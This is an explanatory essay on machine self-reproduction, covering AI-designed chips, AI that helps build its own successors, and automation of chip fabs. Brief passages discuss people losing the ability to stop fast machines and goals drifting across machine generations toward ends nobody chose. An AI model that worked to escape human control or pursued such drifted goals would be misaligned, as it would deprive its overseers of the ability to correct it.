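In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) applies this idea to AI. A living cell manufactures itself. Its metabolism makes proteins and the materials for membranes, the proteins fold into their working shapes only in the regulated fluid inside the cell, and the membranes and their transport proteins regulate that fluid. Each process depends on the others, so the cell has one basic goal, to go on existing, which nobody gave it. A bacterium that swims toward food is acting on its own behalf, in Jaeger's sense, without thinking or having intentions.

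An algorithm, on the other hand, gets its instructions, its objective and its computer from people. Jaeger accepts that it can have some autonomy, because it may choose among tasks or objectives without anyone stepping in. But he argues that it always does so on someone's behalf, so it isn't a true agent. He says more computing power or data won't make it one, because agency depends on how a system is organized, not its size.

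Jaeger accepts that software can imitate self-production, as von Neumann's cellular machine does. He doubts that imitation is enough, because engineers deliberately keep software separate from hardware. Unlike a cell's DNA, which helps produce the enzymes that read it, a program doesn't produce the computer that runs it. Jaeger thinks putting the program in a robot makes no difference if it still runs on an ordinary digital computer. He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biology laboratory.

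Even if this is right about agency, a system with no goals of its own could still do all the tasks needed to build its successor. Jaeger allows that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks, and the work includes tasks like designing a chip or repairing a robot.

The argument would also be circular if someone used it to show that machines can never make themselves, because it starts from the observation that they don't make themselves now and concludes that they have no goals of their own. In an industry that made its own chips, software would help produce the hardware that runs it. Jaeger could correctly reply that the software is still separable from the hardware, since the same chips could run another program, but that wouldn't stop the industry from growing.

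It is also hard to say why a goal has to come from inside a system to count as its own. Jaeger notes that natural selection often produces the behavior that keeps an organism alive. A bacterium looks for food because it inherited the habit from ancestors that survived by doing so, not because it chose to. On Jaeger's account, the bacterium still differs from a program because it keeps itself in existence by looking for food, which a program doesn't do by serving its users. This difference would shrink if machines had to keep making replacements for themselves to keep running.

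A goal can outlast the person who set it. A foundation may keep paying for scholarships long after its founder has died, although none of the present trustees chose its purpose. Machines could pass on a goal by copying it into each successor along with the design. A copying error could change the goal, just as an error can change the description on von Neumann's tape, and the machines might eventually pursue something nobody had asked for.

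Given a general goal, machines could also make many of the choices that people now make for each generation. If the goal were to do more computing with the same amount of electricity, they could measure which calculations use the most power and design the next chip to do those more efficiently. People would supply the general goal once and would not need to write a new specification for each chip.

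### Granting money and permission

People still make decisions about money and permission. Every new chip factory needs investors, a site, permits and a connection to the power grid. Unlike design, granting permission takes no skill that machines lack, since a program can fill in an approval form. The approval is valid because of rules that people made and could change. A company could also let software spend a budget and reinvest the proceeds, so that one approval covered many generations of machines.

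Money matters because other people own things or do work that the machines need. For example, the machines have to pay for ore if people run the mine. If no people are left and machines run everything, including the mine and the power station, there is nobody to pay. The machines would still have to decide which factory gets the steel, but they could do that by planning instead of using prices.

Permission likewise matters only while someone can refuse it. Cotra's test for self-sufficient AI concerns what would happen if every human died, so permission is irrelevant to it. Permission does affect how soon machines could pass the test, since people would first have to let them take over the work. Cotra's prediction that companies will race to automate their supply chains is partly a prediction that people will give that permission.

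People may also find it harder to withdraw permission than to grant it. Wiener pointed out that an operator needs both a way to stop a machine and enough warning to use it, and a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it is doing. He compared this to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he doesn't know the spell that stops it. Someone who can't stop a process may still legally own it, but it no longer depends on their consent.

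### Butler's clover

People may go on doing at least one of these things for every new generation of machines. Samuel Butler argued that this wouldn't prevent machines from reproducing. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has destroyed most of its machines after a scholar warned that they would come to dominate mankind. The scholar considers the objection that machines make other machines only because people cause them to. He replies that red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, yet nobody says the clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people could be part of the machines' system in the same way.

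He also answers the objection that machines don't make their own kind, since no steam engine ever built another. Specialized machines make each part of the engine and others assemble the parts, so he sees no reason to look for a single parent. *The Next Evolution* describes this as an early version of the idea that a diverse group of machines might reproduce collectively.

The clover is a good counterexample to the claim that anything that needs outside help can't reproduce, but it doesn't show that machines do reproduce. Making a copy of an old chair also requires a carpenter, and we don't say that chairs have a reproductive system. Clover makes the pollen, grows the seed and supplies the instructions for the new plant, while the bee only moves the pollen. A chair contributes no work to making its copy; the carpenter does it all. Whether computers are more like clover or chairs depends on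 how much of the work machines do in making new ones, which we can't learn from Butler's comparison.

The name we give the process also doesn't settle what would happen without people. Red clover set little seed in New Zealand until settlers brought in bumblebees from England in 1885. The clover had a reproductive system all along, but it needed the bees to produce much seed. Similarly, machines that could reproduce only with human help would stop reproducing if people disappeared.

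Still, a patient person with a fine brush can do the bee's job and pollinate clover by hand. People do much more to make a new computer than a bee does to make clover, including a good part of the design.

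## How far computers now design computers

Engineers design a chip by turning a description of what it should do into a precise drawing of every layer the factory has to make. In 1971, people drew the Intel 4004, an early processor with about 2,300 transistors (tiny electrical switches), by hand. The largest processors now have more than 100 billion transistors, so software has to do the detailed drawing. A new leading chip still costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026).

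Krishna and colleagues work at Verkor, a startup whose AI agent carried out the whole design process for a small processor, VerCore. People gave the agent a 219-word requirements document, and it produced several versions of a finished layout in 12 hours.

### Specification and architecture

The *specification* says what the chip must do and how fast, small and economical it must be. The *architecture* is the general plan for meeting those requirements. Conventional software can estimate an architecture's speed by simulating it running typical programs, but engineers have to propose the architecture.

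Verkor also specified much of the architecture in its 219 words. It named the set of instructions the processor had to carry out, part of a free standard called RISC-V, and asked for a simple five-stage pipeline. A pipeline works like an assembly line, so one stage can carry out an instruction while an earlier stage decodes the next. The agent worked out the details, wrote a design proposal and reviewed it before building anything.

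The document also set targets. The processor was to aim for 1.6 billion clock ticks a second (1.6 GHz) and use at most 1.5 ticks per instruction on average. Both numbers matter, because

instructions per second = ticks per second ÷ ticks per instruction.

A designer can often make a processor's clock faster by splitting the work into smaller steps, but each instruction may then need more clock ticks. Krishna and colleagues found that the agent sometimes produced a much worse processor when they left out the limit on ticks per instruction. When they included the limit, the agent counted the ticks in its own tests and corrected the design, but someone had to know to include it.

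Agents have also worked on less conventional architectures, including a processor called Frostbite, which they tuned on ten of 25 test programs. It did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple processor that handles instructions in order, according to Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. On the 15 programs that the agents hadn't used for tuning, it did 3.83 times as much, so some of the gain was specific to the tuning programs, but most of it carried over. These results come from tests of the design, before anyone had made the chip.

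In another project, *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents started from a very basic processor and improved it. A person set the goals, approved the work, decided when to stop and suggested the main directions, such as starting several instructions at once or running them out of order. The agents did the detailed design and tested it, partly on a reconfigurable chip. One agent could manage the others by giving them written tasks, each with a hypothesis to test and conditions for accepting the result.

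### Describing the logic

Engineers next describe the circuit in a language such as Verilog. This description, called *register-transfer level* or RTL, says what values the chip stores and how they change at each tick. For example, the line

```
assign total = a + b;
```

asks for a circuit that continuously adds two numbers. It doesn't say which transistors to use. Since the late 1980s, engineers have relied on *synthesis* software to turn such lines into networks of simple components called logic gates.

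People used to write nearly all the RTL, and language models can now write it too. Verkor's agent wrote all of VerCore's, including a fast multiplier that nobody had asked for. But it sometimes reasoned about Verilog as if it were an ordinary program, whose lines run one after another, rather than a description of a circuit, whose parts all run at once. For example, it once wrongly concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make the chip faster. It corrected such errors after the design tools reported the actual delays.

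*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an AI system that changed the RTL, the code describing a chip's circuits, of a Google chip. Language models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the system gives the models some of the best versions when it asks for more. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip. Google's engineers checked the change and included it in a forthcoming TPU.

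AlphaEvolve, an AI system, found a small saving in the design of the kind of chip that runs AI. Novikov and colleagues note that the synthesis software later in the process found the same saving independently, but AlphaEvolve found it earlier and in a form that engineers could read.

### Checking the design

A company can't rewire a finished chip the way it can correct software after selling it, and producing the first batch can cost tens of millions of dollars. Engineers therefore try to find every mistake before production. Krishna and colleagues cite estimates that this *verification* accounts for more than half of a project's total spending.

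Even a small circuit can have too many possible inputs to test them all. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, which would take about 585 years to check at a billion tests a second. Engineers therefore simulate the chip on selected inputs and use *formal verification* software to prove that some properties hold for every input. The engineers decide which behavior to test and when they have tested enough.

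Verkor's agent wrote tests for each part of VerCore and then for the whole processor. It ran the same programs on its design and on Spike, a standard software simulator of RISC-V processors, and compared the results step by step. In one test, the design stored its third value in the wrong place. The agent traced the error to a jump in the program. The processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump and should have discarded it, but carried it out. The agent identified the faulty circuit and worked out what needed fixing.

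This worked well because Spike supplied the right answers. A new kind of chip has no such reference until someone writes one, and if that reference is wrong, the agent may build the mistake into the chip. Krishna and colleagues expect engineers to do more of the verification work at the start, so that agents have good tests to design against.

Architect Labs says that its system also wrote all the verification code for Redwood, the AI chip that two people specified. The tests exercised more than 95% of each module's code and listed functions, according to *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* ("A chip designed entirely by AI, a world first!"), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 华尔街见闻. The company says it found no bugs when it moved the design from simulation to an FPGA. A test can run a line of code without revealing its mistakes, so 95% coverage doesn't mean that 95% of possible mistakes are gone,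 and running real AI models on the FPGA was a stronger check.

### Laying out the chip

The next step is to give every gate a place and connect the gates with wires. Signals take time to pass through gates and wires, and they must get through the slowest chain of gates between two storage points within one clock tick. At 1.48 GHz, a tick lasts about 0.68 billionths of a second. Space for wires is also limited, and too much switching in a small area makes it hot.

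For decades, place-and-route software has positioned a chip's components and routed the wires between them. Engineers choose its settings, examine the results and revise the RTL, the code that describes the chip's logic, if a signal arrives late. They may also place the largest blocks themselves.

Verkor's agent used an open-source program, OpenROAD, for this work. This conventional software still placed the gates, while the agent took over the engineer's job of running it and acting on its reports. The agent took versions of VerCore that handled jumps differently through layout before choosing one. The best version ran at 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz target. The agent could have continued, but people stopped it after it had used a certain amount of computation.

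Google had tried to replace part of the placement software itself. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. A neural network placed large blocks, mostly memory, one at a time on a grid. A conventional method then placed the many small gates around them. The network got its score only when the layout was complete:

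score = −(wire length) − λ × (congestion) − γ × (density)

Congestion measures how crowded the wires are, and density how tightly the components are packed. The numbers λ and γ set how much each counts toward the score. Engineers care about the finished chip's speed and power, but those take much longer to calculate, so the score is used as a rough substitute.

Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that their method took under six hours to produce chip layouts as good as or better than those human experts took months to make. Google used the method on TPUs that it manufactured.

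### The dispute over Google's baselines

Critics asked whether the method was better than other software. One old alternative is *simulated annealing*, which makes random changes to a layout and keeps improvements. It also accepts some worse layouts so that it doesn't get stuck, but does so less often as the search goes on. Google researchers including Satrajit Chatterjee reported in 2022 that a well-tuned version did better than the neural network. Google said the researchers' work didn't meet its standards for publication.

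Outsiders couldn't repeat the original comparison because Google's chip designs were secret. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the missing parts of the method and tested it on public designs. Simulated annealing and a commercial program generally gave better results. They also found that the method worked better when it started from a rough layout made by commercial software, which made it harder to tell how much the neural network had contributed.

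Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that this wasn't a fair test. Google had first trained the original network on other chip blocks, while Cheng's team trained theirs from scratch. According to the reply, Cheng's team also used much less computing power and stopped training too early. The team could not have used Google's pre-trained network, because Google had not released one when they did the work.

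*Nature*, which had published the original paper, reviewed it and let it stand with an addendum. By 2024 Google said the method had placed 25 blocks in its latest TPU, up from ten in an earlier one. Google has little reason to put bad layouts in its own chips, so this is good evidence that the method is useful. It is weaker evidence that the method beats the best alternatives, because showing that would require a public comparison that both sides accept.

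For the question of whether computers can lay out computers, it hardly matters who was right. The neural network's strongest rivals were other programs.

### The file for the factory

The result is a file, often in GDSII, a format that dates from the 1970s. It contains the shapes in each layer of the chip, such as the outlines of the wires. Software checks that the shapes follow the factory's rules, for example that no two wires are too close together. Engineers call sending the file to the factory *tape-out*. People still decide whether the design is good enough to justify the cost.

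Nobody manufactured VerCore. Verkor tested it only in simulation, as *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* points out. The agent drew the layout for ASAP7, a set of rules that researchers and students use to practice designing chips for a typical 7-nanometer factory. No real factory uses those exact rules, so someone would have to redo the layout before making the chip.

VerCore is also small, with a layout 70 micrometers on a side, about the width of a human hair. The layout leaves out the fast memory that a processor needs close by. On CoreMark, a standard speed test, VerCore scored about the same in simulation as an Intel Celeron SU2300, a budget laptop processor more than a decade old.

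At least one other person has got similar results with far fewer resources. Hsu, who has no institutional affiliation, used an AI agent on a single workstation with an ordinary consumer subscription. The agent took two RISC-V processors to layouts that passed the rule checks for a 130-nanometer process run by the American manufacturer SkyWater. They ran at 100 MHz in simulation. Hsu then adapted one of the processors to ASAP7, which is not a real factory's process, and it reached about 1.5 GHz.

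### How often it works

A successful demonstration doesn't show how often agents succeed. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on 33 circuit design tasks, each running from specification to layout. Twenty-four were for digital circuits, which work with ones and zeros, and nine were for analog circuits, which work with continuously varying signals. Over 396 runs, 25.0% of the final digital designs and 35.2% of the analog ones met all the requirements.

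Some agents found a working design and then lost it while trying to improve it. Others correctly diagnosed a fault but couldn't repair it, or missed how a change at one stage would affect another. Saving every working version is a simple remedy for the first problem. Machines can also try many times and keep the best result, but this helps only if the tests distinguish good designs from bad ones.

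Larger chips are harder, though Krishna and colleagues say the amount of code isn't the main obstacle. Their agent could still fix faults in a more complicated processor, which had 13 stages and ran instructions out of order, but it needed guidance from someone who knew that kind of processor. It often made poor architectural choices at first, and once it tried to restructure the whole pipeline when it should have looked for a simpler fault. The researchers therefore believe experienced human architects will remain critical.

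That was in March 2026. By May the same team had described a second version of the agent, which took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models. *CHIA* (2026), a paper on designing hardware and software together, cites their report. In September, Synopsys, a major supplier of chip-design software, announced seven specialized agents that companies can combine with their own, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). But Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has said that going from a prompt to the design of a whole GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, is a distant goal.

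Software sometimes finds designs that engineers wouldn't have tried. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes wireless circuits that researchers at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras generated with a neural network and an evolutionary algorithm. The circuits performed well even though they broke the usual rules of thumb. So an agent may be weak at architecture partly because it lacks good ways to test its ideas early, and not only because it lacks ideas.

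### A manufactured chip that AI helped design

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a much larger chip than VerCore and, unlike VerCore, has been built. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), whom OpenAI invited to inspect and test the chip, reported that it outperformed its rivals. In OpenAI's own comparison, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as leading commercial systems when both ran at full capacity.

AI's contribution is harder to measure here because people did so much of the work. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with exploring possible designs, speeding up testing and helping to fit more arithmetic circuits into the chip. OpenAI's June announcement also credited the company's engineers and Broadcom's experience in turning designs into chips. OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out, while Shan and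 colleagues count about 16 months from when the company began hiring the team. Either would be fast, but nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison, so we can't tell how much time the AI saved.

AI also writes programs for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. For some parts of one model, its code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. OpenAI designed the chip to behave predictably enough for AI to program it well. Chip design has therefore started to take account of how well AI can program the chip, although people decided that it should.

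### AI that helps design AI

A computer's successor may also be a better program running on the same chips. To make a new AI model, developers choose the structure of its neural network, collect data, write training code and run experiments.

Software has done parts of the work of designing AI systems for years. Zoph and Le (2017), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network to propose the structures of others. Their system trained each proposed network, measured its accuracy and used the result to improve the next proposals. People chose the task and the range of possible structures. AlphaEvolve later sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut the training time by 1%. Gemini models proposed AlphaEvolve's changes, so they helped to shorten the training of their own successors.

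Agents can now also improve their own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a programming agent rewrite the software that controlled how it worked. They kept an archive of the versions and tested each on programming problems. On one test, the share of problems the agent solved rose from 20% to 50%. The agent changed its tools and working methods, but the language model inside it stayed the same.

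Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. It published the estimate in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Anthropic got this estimate by having its own models rate the work. "Led" means more than helping or writing the code, though people were still supervising. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and over 90% in September, according to an October securities filing. If Claude wrote nearly all the code but led only about a quarter of the work, people must still have been directing a lot of the work it wrote code for.

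The 26% figure depends on where the raters draw the line between leading and helping, and models may misjudge how much credit models deserve. If they give too much, they probably did so in February as well, so the increase is better supported than the exact level, as long as Anthropic rated both months the same way.

People still contribute judgment about what to investigate. In one test that Anthropic cites, an AI system has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. But in this test, someone has already chosen the question and found a method that works. A researcher planning a new model has to decide which of a hundred possible experiments to run with limited computing time.

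The share of work that AI leads is not a measure of how much faster the work goes. Suppose Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before. The whole job would take 74% of the original time, so it would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the whole job would go at most ten times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 10%. This limit is called Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl.

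Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to a METR analysis reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If AI caused all of that increase, it must also have sped up work that people led. METR had extensive access to the company, but outsiders can't fully check its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

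### Robots that computers designed

Computers have also designed robot bodies. Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, started with a simulated population of 200 machines, built from bars, motors that changed a bar's length, and artificial neurons that controlled the motors. The program made random changes, such as adding a bar or rewiring a neuron, and gave machines that moved farther a better chance of having offspring. After several hundred generations, some machines could crawl.

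A 3D printer then made the bodies of a few successful designs in plastic, and people fitted the motors. The real robots crawled too, although some slipped on the floor and didn't travel as far as in the simulation. People had also chosen the parts, written the simulator and set crawling as the goal.

In 2015 Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, at the University of Cambridge and ETH Zurich, tested robot designs by building them instead of simulating them (*Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*). A robot arm, which the press called a "mother robot", glued together small cubes, some containing motors, and a camera measured how fast each robot moved on a table. A program kept the designs of the fastest robots and changed or combined others to produce the next generation. The team ran this process five times, each with ten generations of ten robots, and the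 best robots at the end moved about twice as fast as the best at the start.

People supplied the cubes, the glue and the arm, and chose speed as the goal. The "children" could shuffle across a table but, unlike their "mother", they couldn't pick up a cube, so they couldn't build robots of their own.

### Self-designing machines since 2020

Both robot projects relied on random variation. *The Next Evolution* contrasts this with a parent machine that deliberately designs a better successor. In 2020, Taylor and Dorin knew of no serious scientific work on that idea. The closest they had found was research, such as Richard Laing's, on machines that inspect their own bodies and pass on changes acquired during their lifetimes.

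Their verdict fits physical machines better than software. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. But such proofs are very hard to find for realistic programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which is named after it, tests changes instead of requiring proof that they will help.

Since then, using computers to design computers has become ordinary engineering work. Companies use AI models to write the code for new models and to improve the chips that will run them, and at least one company tries to estimate how much of this work the models do. The models deliberately propose improvements, as the science fiction writers imagined, though people still choose most of the goals.

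Redwood came especially close to a computer working on its own design. According to 华尔街见闻, Architect Labs says that AI models running on Redwood found ways to improve its circuit timing and the software it used. The company also says it can usually produce, check and load a new version within 48 hours of a change to the specification. This is possible because Redwood runs on an FPGA, whereas each new version of a design in its own silicon would have to be made in a factory.

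## Making chips without people

Turning a chip design file into a physical chip requires a chip factory, or *fab*. A leading fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States.

Plans for self-copying factories usually leave out chipmaking, partly because it requires so much precision. A robot arm still works if one of its bolts is a hair's breadth too long, but the finest features on a chip are thousands of times narrower than a hair. No robot can assemble parts that small, so a chip factory has to form billions of them in place, using machines that are themselves very hard to make.

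Chipmaking machines also run on chips. An industry that had lost all its chips couldn't restart its fabs, so a self-copying system would need some chips in its seed and would have to make replacements before those wore out.

### From silicon to a finished chip

Chipmaking starts with silicon in which at most about one atom in a billion is something else. Suppliers melt the silicon, slowly pull a single large crystal out of the melt, slice the crystal into disks called *wafers*, and polish them. Wafers for the most advanced chips are 300 millimeters across, about the size of a dinner plate, and each has room for roughly 60 of the largest AI chips.

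The fab then builds up the circuits in dozens of layers. For most layers it goes through this cycle at least once:

1. *Deposition.* A machine covers the wafer with a thin film of metal, insulator or another material, sometimes only a few atoms thick.
2. *Lithography.* A machine coats the film with *photoresist*, a chemical that changes when light hits it. Another projects the layer's pattern onto the photoresist, and a liquid then washes part of it away, leaving the pattern.
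3. *Etching.* A reactive gas eats away the film wherever the photoresist has gone. The fab then removes the rest of the photoresist.

Between these steps, other machines add impurities that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat, clean the wafer and measure the results. After the last layer, machines test each chip with fine probes. In *packaging*, machines cut the wafer into chips, attach the ones that pass to a base with electrical contacts, often next to memory chips, and test them again.

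A wafer goes through thousands of steps, which can take months, according to the Samsung engineer. Even tiny error rates at each step can greatly reduce the *yield*, the share of chips that work. If each of 1,000 steps ruins one chip in a thousand, only about 37% of the chips survive (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). If each step ruins one in ten thousand, about 90% survive.

Dust is one cause of bad chips. The engineer puts the limit for fab air at 10 or 100 particles per cubic foot, counting those at least half a micrometer wide, whereas ordinary room air can contain hundreds of thousands. A particle of that size is more than 20 times as wide as the finest wires on a leading chip. People constantly shed skin and fibers, which gives fabs a reason other than wages to keep workers away from the wafers.

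Other faults are harder to trace. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when the fab is processing a thousand wafers a day. Nobody can simulate all these interactions, so engineers run wafers, look at what failed, adjust the machines and try again. The Samsung engineer says this has taken leading fabs one to two years.

### The suppliers behind a fab

Printing the finest patterns takes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes the machines. Each costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons. To produce the light, a laser vaporizes 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Glass would absorb the light, so the machine directs it with mirrors. A fab waits 12 to 18 months for a machine. Assembly alone takes four or five months, or seven to nine including setup in the fab.

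Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026) maps the AI supply chain as 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of these stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. The map traces an insulating film in Nvidia's chips back to Brazilian sugarcane, and neon gas back to Ukrainian steel mills.

| What a leading fab needs | What it does | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
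| EUV lithography machines | Print the finest patterns | ASML (Netherlands) |
| EUV mirrors | Direct and focus the light | Zeiss (Germany) |
| Lasers for the EUV light source | Vaporize the tin | TRUMPF (Germany) |
| Most other chipmaking machines | Deposit, etch, inspect and so on | Mainly Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States) and Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Photoresist | Takes the pattern from the light | Shin-Etsu and a few others, mostly Japanese |
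| Neon | Makes up most of the gas in older ultraviolet lasers | Gas companies, which collect it as a by-product at steel mills |

Globaia's map lists Shin-Etsu as the only supplier of photoresist, but several other companies make it. The map also links neon to EUV light, but only the older lasers use neon. Leading fabs still print many layers with those lasers, so they need neon anyway.

To achieve production closure, machines would have to make everything in the table, as well as the spare parts. Etching machines, for example, need replacement parts because they gradually wear away their own chambers. A step with only one supplier isn't necessarily harder to automate, since AI systems would have only one company's methods to learn. But they would have little chance to practice. ASML builds only dozens of EUV machines a year, while a fab may process a thousand wafers a day.

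Building a fab also takes many workers. In November 2026, about 20,000 people were working each day, seven days a week, on a new fab for the memory-chip maker SK Hynix in Yongin, South Korea, according to *SK하이닉스 용인 팹 속 '트리니티팹'* ("The 'Trinity Fab' inside SK Hynix's Yongin fab") (이, 2026). They had finished the frame, which is as tall as a 50-story apartment block, and were putting on the outer panels.

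### What runs by itself in a leading fab

Once a fab is running, machines do nearly all the carrying. Vehicles on overhead rails take sealed boxes of wafers from one machine to the next. At TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips, the transport system connects several large fabs, according to TSMC's *Intelligent Operations*.

Software decides which wafers go to which machine. This is a big job, because TSMC made 12,682 different products with 305 technologies in 2025. A TSMC executive said in about 2021 that each plant had 2,000 to 5,000 machines and had become too complex for people to control (Zafar, *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help*). The executive said that during the pandemic only the engineers who looked after the equipment had to be in the building, and the rest could supervise from elsewhere.

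Software also detects and classifies faults and keeps each process within tight limits, according to TSMC's *Engineering Performance Optimization*. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC says that AI helps to adjust and diagnose machines and inspect products, which frees engineers to solve problems.

The Samsung engineer says that leading fabs are already fully automated except for maintaining and repairing the machines, and compares them to a giant waffle oven with one person sitting beside it in case it breaks. That describes the production line better than the company that runs it. TSMC employs more than 90,000 people, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year* (2026). Not all of them work in fabs, but people still do at least three large jobs there:

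- *Maintenance.* Technicians open the machines, clean them, replace worn parts and find out why they have stopped.
- *Installation.* Crews bring in new machines, connect them to power, gas, water and exhaust pipes, and adjust them until they match the others. In 2022 TSMC was using augmented reality, which adds digital images to what a person sees, to make this work faster.
- *Process engineering.* Engineers choose the temperature, pressure, timing and chemicals for each step, and work out why chips fail.

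Process engineering is mostly thinking and working with data, so better AI could take over much of it without a body. The Samsung engineer expects capable AI to do this kind of work 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people. Maintenance and installation require hands or robots for tasks such as reaching into a machine and undoing a bolt.

### Trials of robots and AI agents

AI agents have started to do some of the diagnosis. 이 (2026) reported in *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'* ("'Agentic AI' enters Intel's fabs") that over eight months, Intel put several to work on the systems that supply its fabs with pure water, cooling, gases and chemicals. When something looks wrong, the agents collect the data, look up similar cases, suggest a remedy and draft a work order. An engineer approves the order and technicians carry it out. Intel found faults 30% faster and saved more than 120,000 hours of labor a year, which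 is about 60 full-time jobs at 2,000 hours each.

Lam Research has built a maintenance robot called Dextro, an arm on a mobile base that cleans etching chambers and replaces worn parts. A human operator controls it, according to Price (2024) in *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*. At launch, it worked with only two series of Lam's own etching machines, as Oitzman noted in *The Robot Report*.

Samsung set up a team in 2026 to develop robots for its fabs. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects it to begin with routine maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. That November, Samsung, SK Hynix and the American memory-chip maker Micron were reportedly working on a common standard for charging mobile robots in fabs, according to Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*. This suggests that they expect to buy many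 robots.

The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries already uses Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to inspect equipment. In Singapore, two Spots did more than 90,000 inspections between April and November 2026 in the areas beneath the clean rooms, where the pumps and pipes are. Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026) gives their success rate as 99%. In early 2027, GlobalFoundries will start testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, to find out which jobs it could do and what the fab would have to change.

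A 99% success rate means about 900 failed inspections. Those failures hardly matter if the robot can walk back and look again, but mistakes in repairs are more serious. The Samsung engineer imagines a robot fitting the wrong seal to a machine because it looks almost the same as the right one. The fab could lose an enormous amount of money, so it would want months of tests showing that robots are substantially more reliable than people before letting them do repairs.

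These trials show that companies are working on automating maintenance, the job the Samsung engineer names as the exception to full automation. But none shows a robot maintaining a leading fab's main equipment unaided.

### If every chip worker vanished

Chip workers' knowledge may be the hardest thing to replace. In their conversation about self-sufficient AI, Cotra and Lee imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem, and much of this isn't in any textbook.

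Philosophers call know-how that people have but haven't written down *tacit knowledge*. The sociologist Harry Collins studied it in the early 1970s, when several British laboratories were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that none succeeded from written sources alone, and that those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one. In 2023 John Naughton recalled this research in a *Guardian* column about TSMC's difficulties in moving production to the United States. As the software-testing site DevelopSense summarizes the column, documents didn't work very well on their own, and people needed to be in the same place and watch one another solve problems.

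Andy Grove, a former chief executive of Intel, thought the United States had lost some of this knowledge by sending manufacturing abroad. He said in 2010 that Americans had broken "the chain of experience that is so important in technological evolution", according to Contrary Research's *Building an American TSMC*. TSMC got a fab in Arizona into production in late 2024, but it could send experienced workers from Taiwan to help, whereas in Lee's scenario there would be no people to send.

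Cotra replies that the knowledge wouldn't vanish with the workers, because companies would already have trained AI systems to do the work. She adds that AI may come to learn well enough to work out the missing knowledge by reading the textbooks, trying things, doing badly at first and improving.

**Learning the work beforehand.** The first reply depends on whether training AI to do this work would be profitable, and Lee isn't sure it would be. Automation would save wages, but he doubts that a fab would run much faster without people, since most of its routine tasks are probably automated already. Still, at an average of $136,000 in pay and benefits, TSMC's 90,000 employees cost about $12 billion a year, enough to build a new fab at the lower end of the price range.

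Cotra expects most of the gain to come from building more fabs, because TSMC can't keep up with the demand for AI chips. Lee suggests that the difficulty of passing on expertise may be what holds back new fabs in America. If he is right, that strengthens Cotra's first reply, because the scarcer the expertise, the more a company would gain by putting it into software. Lee agrees that companies will try to do this.

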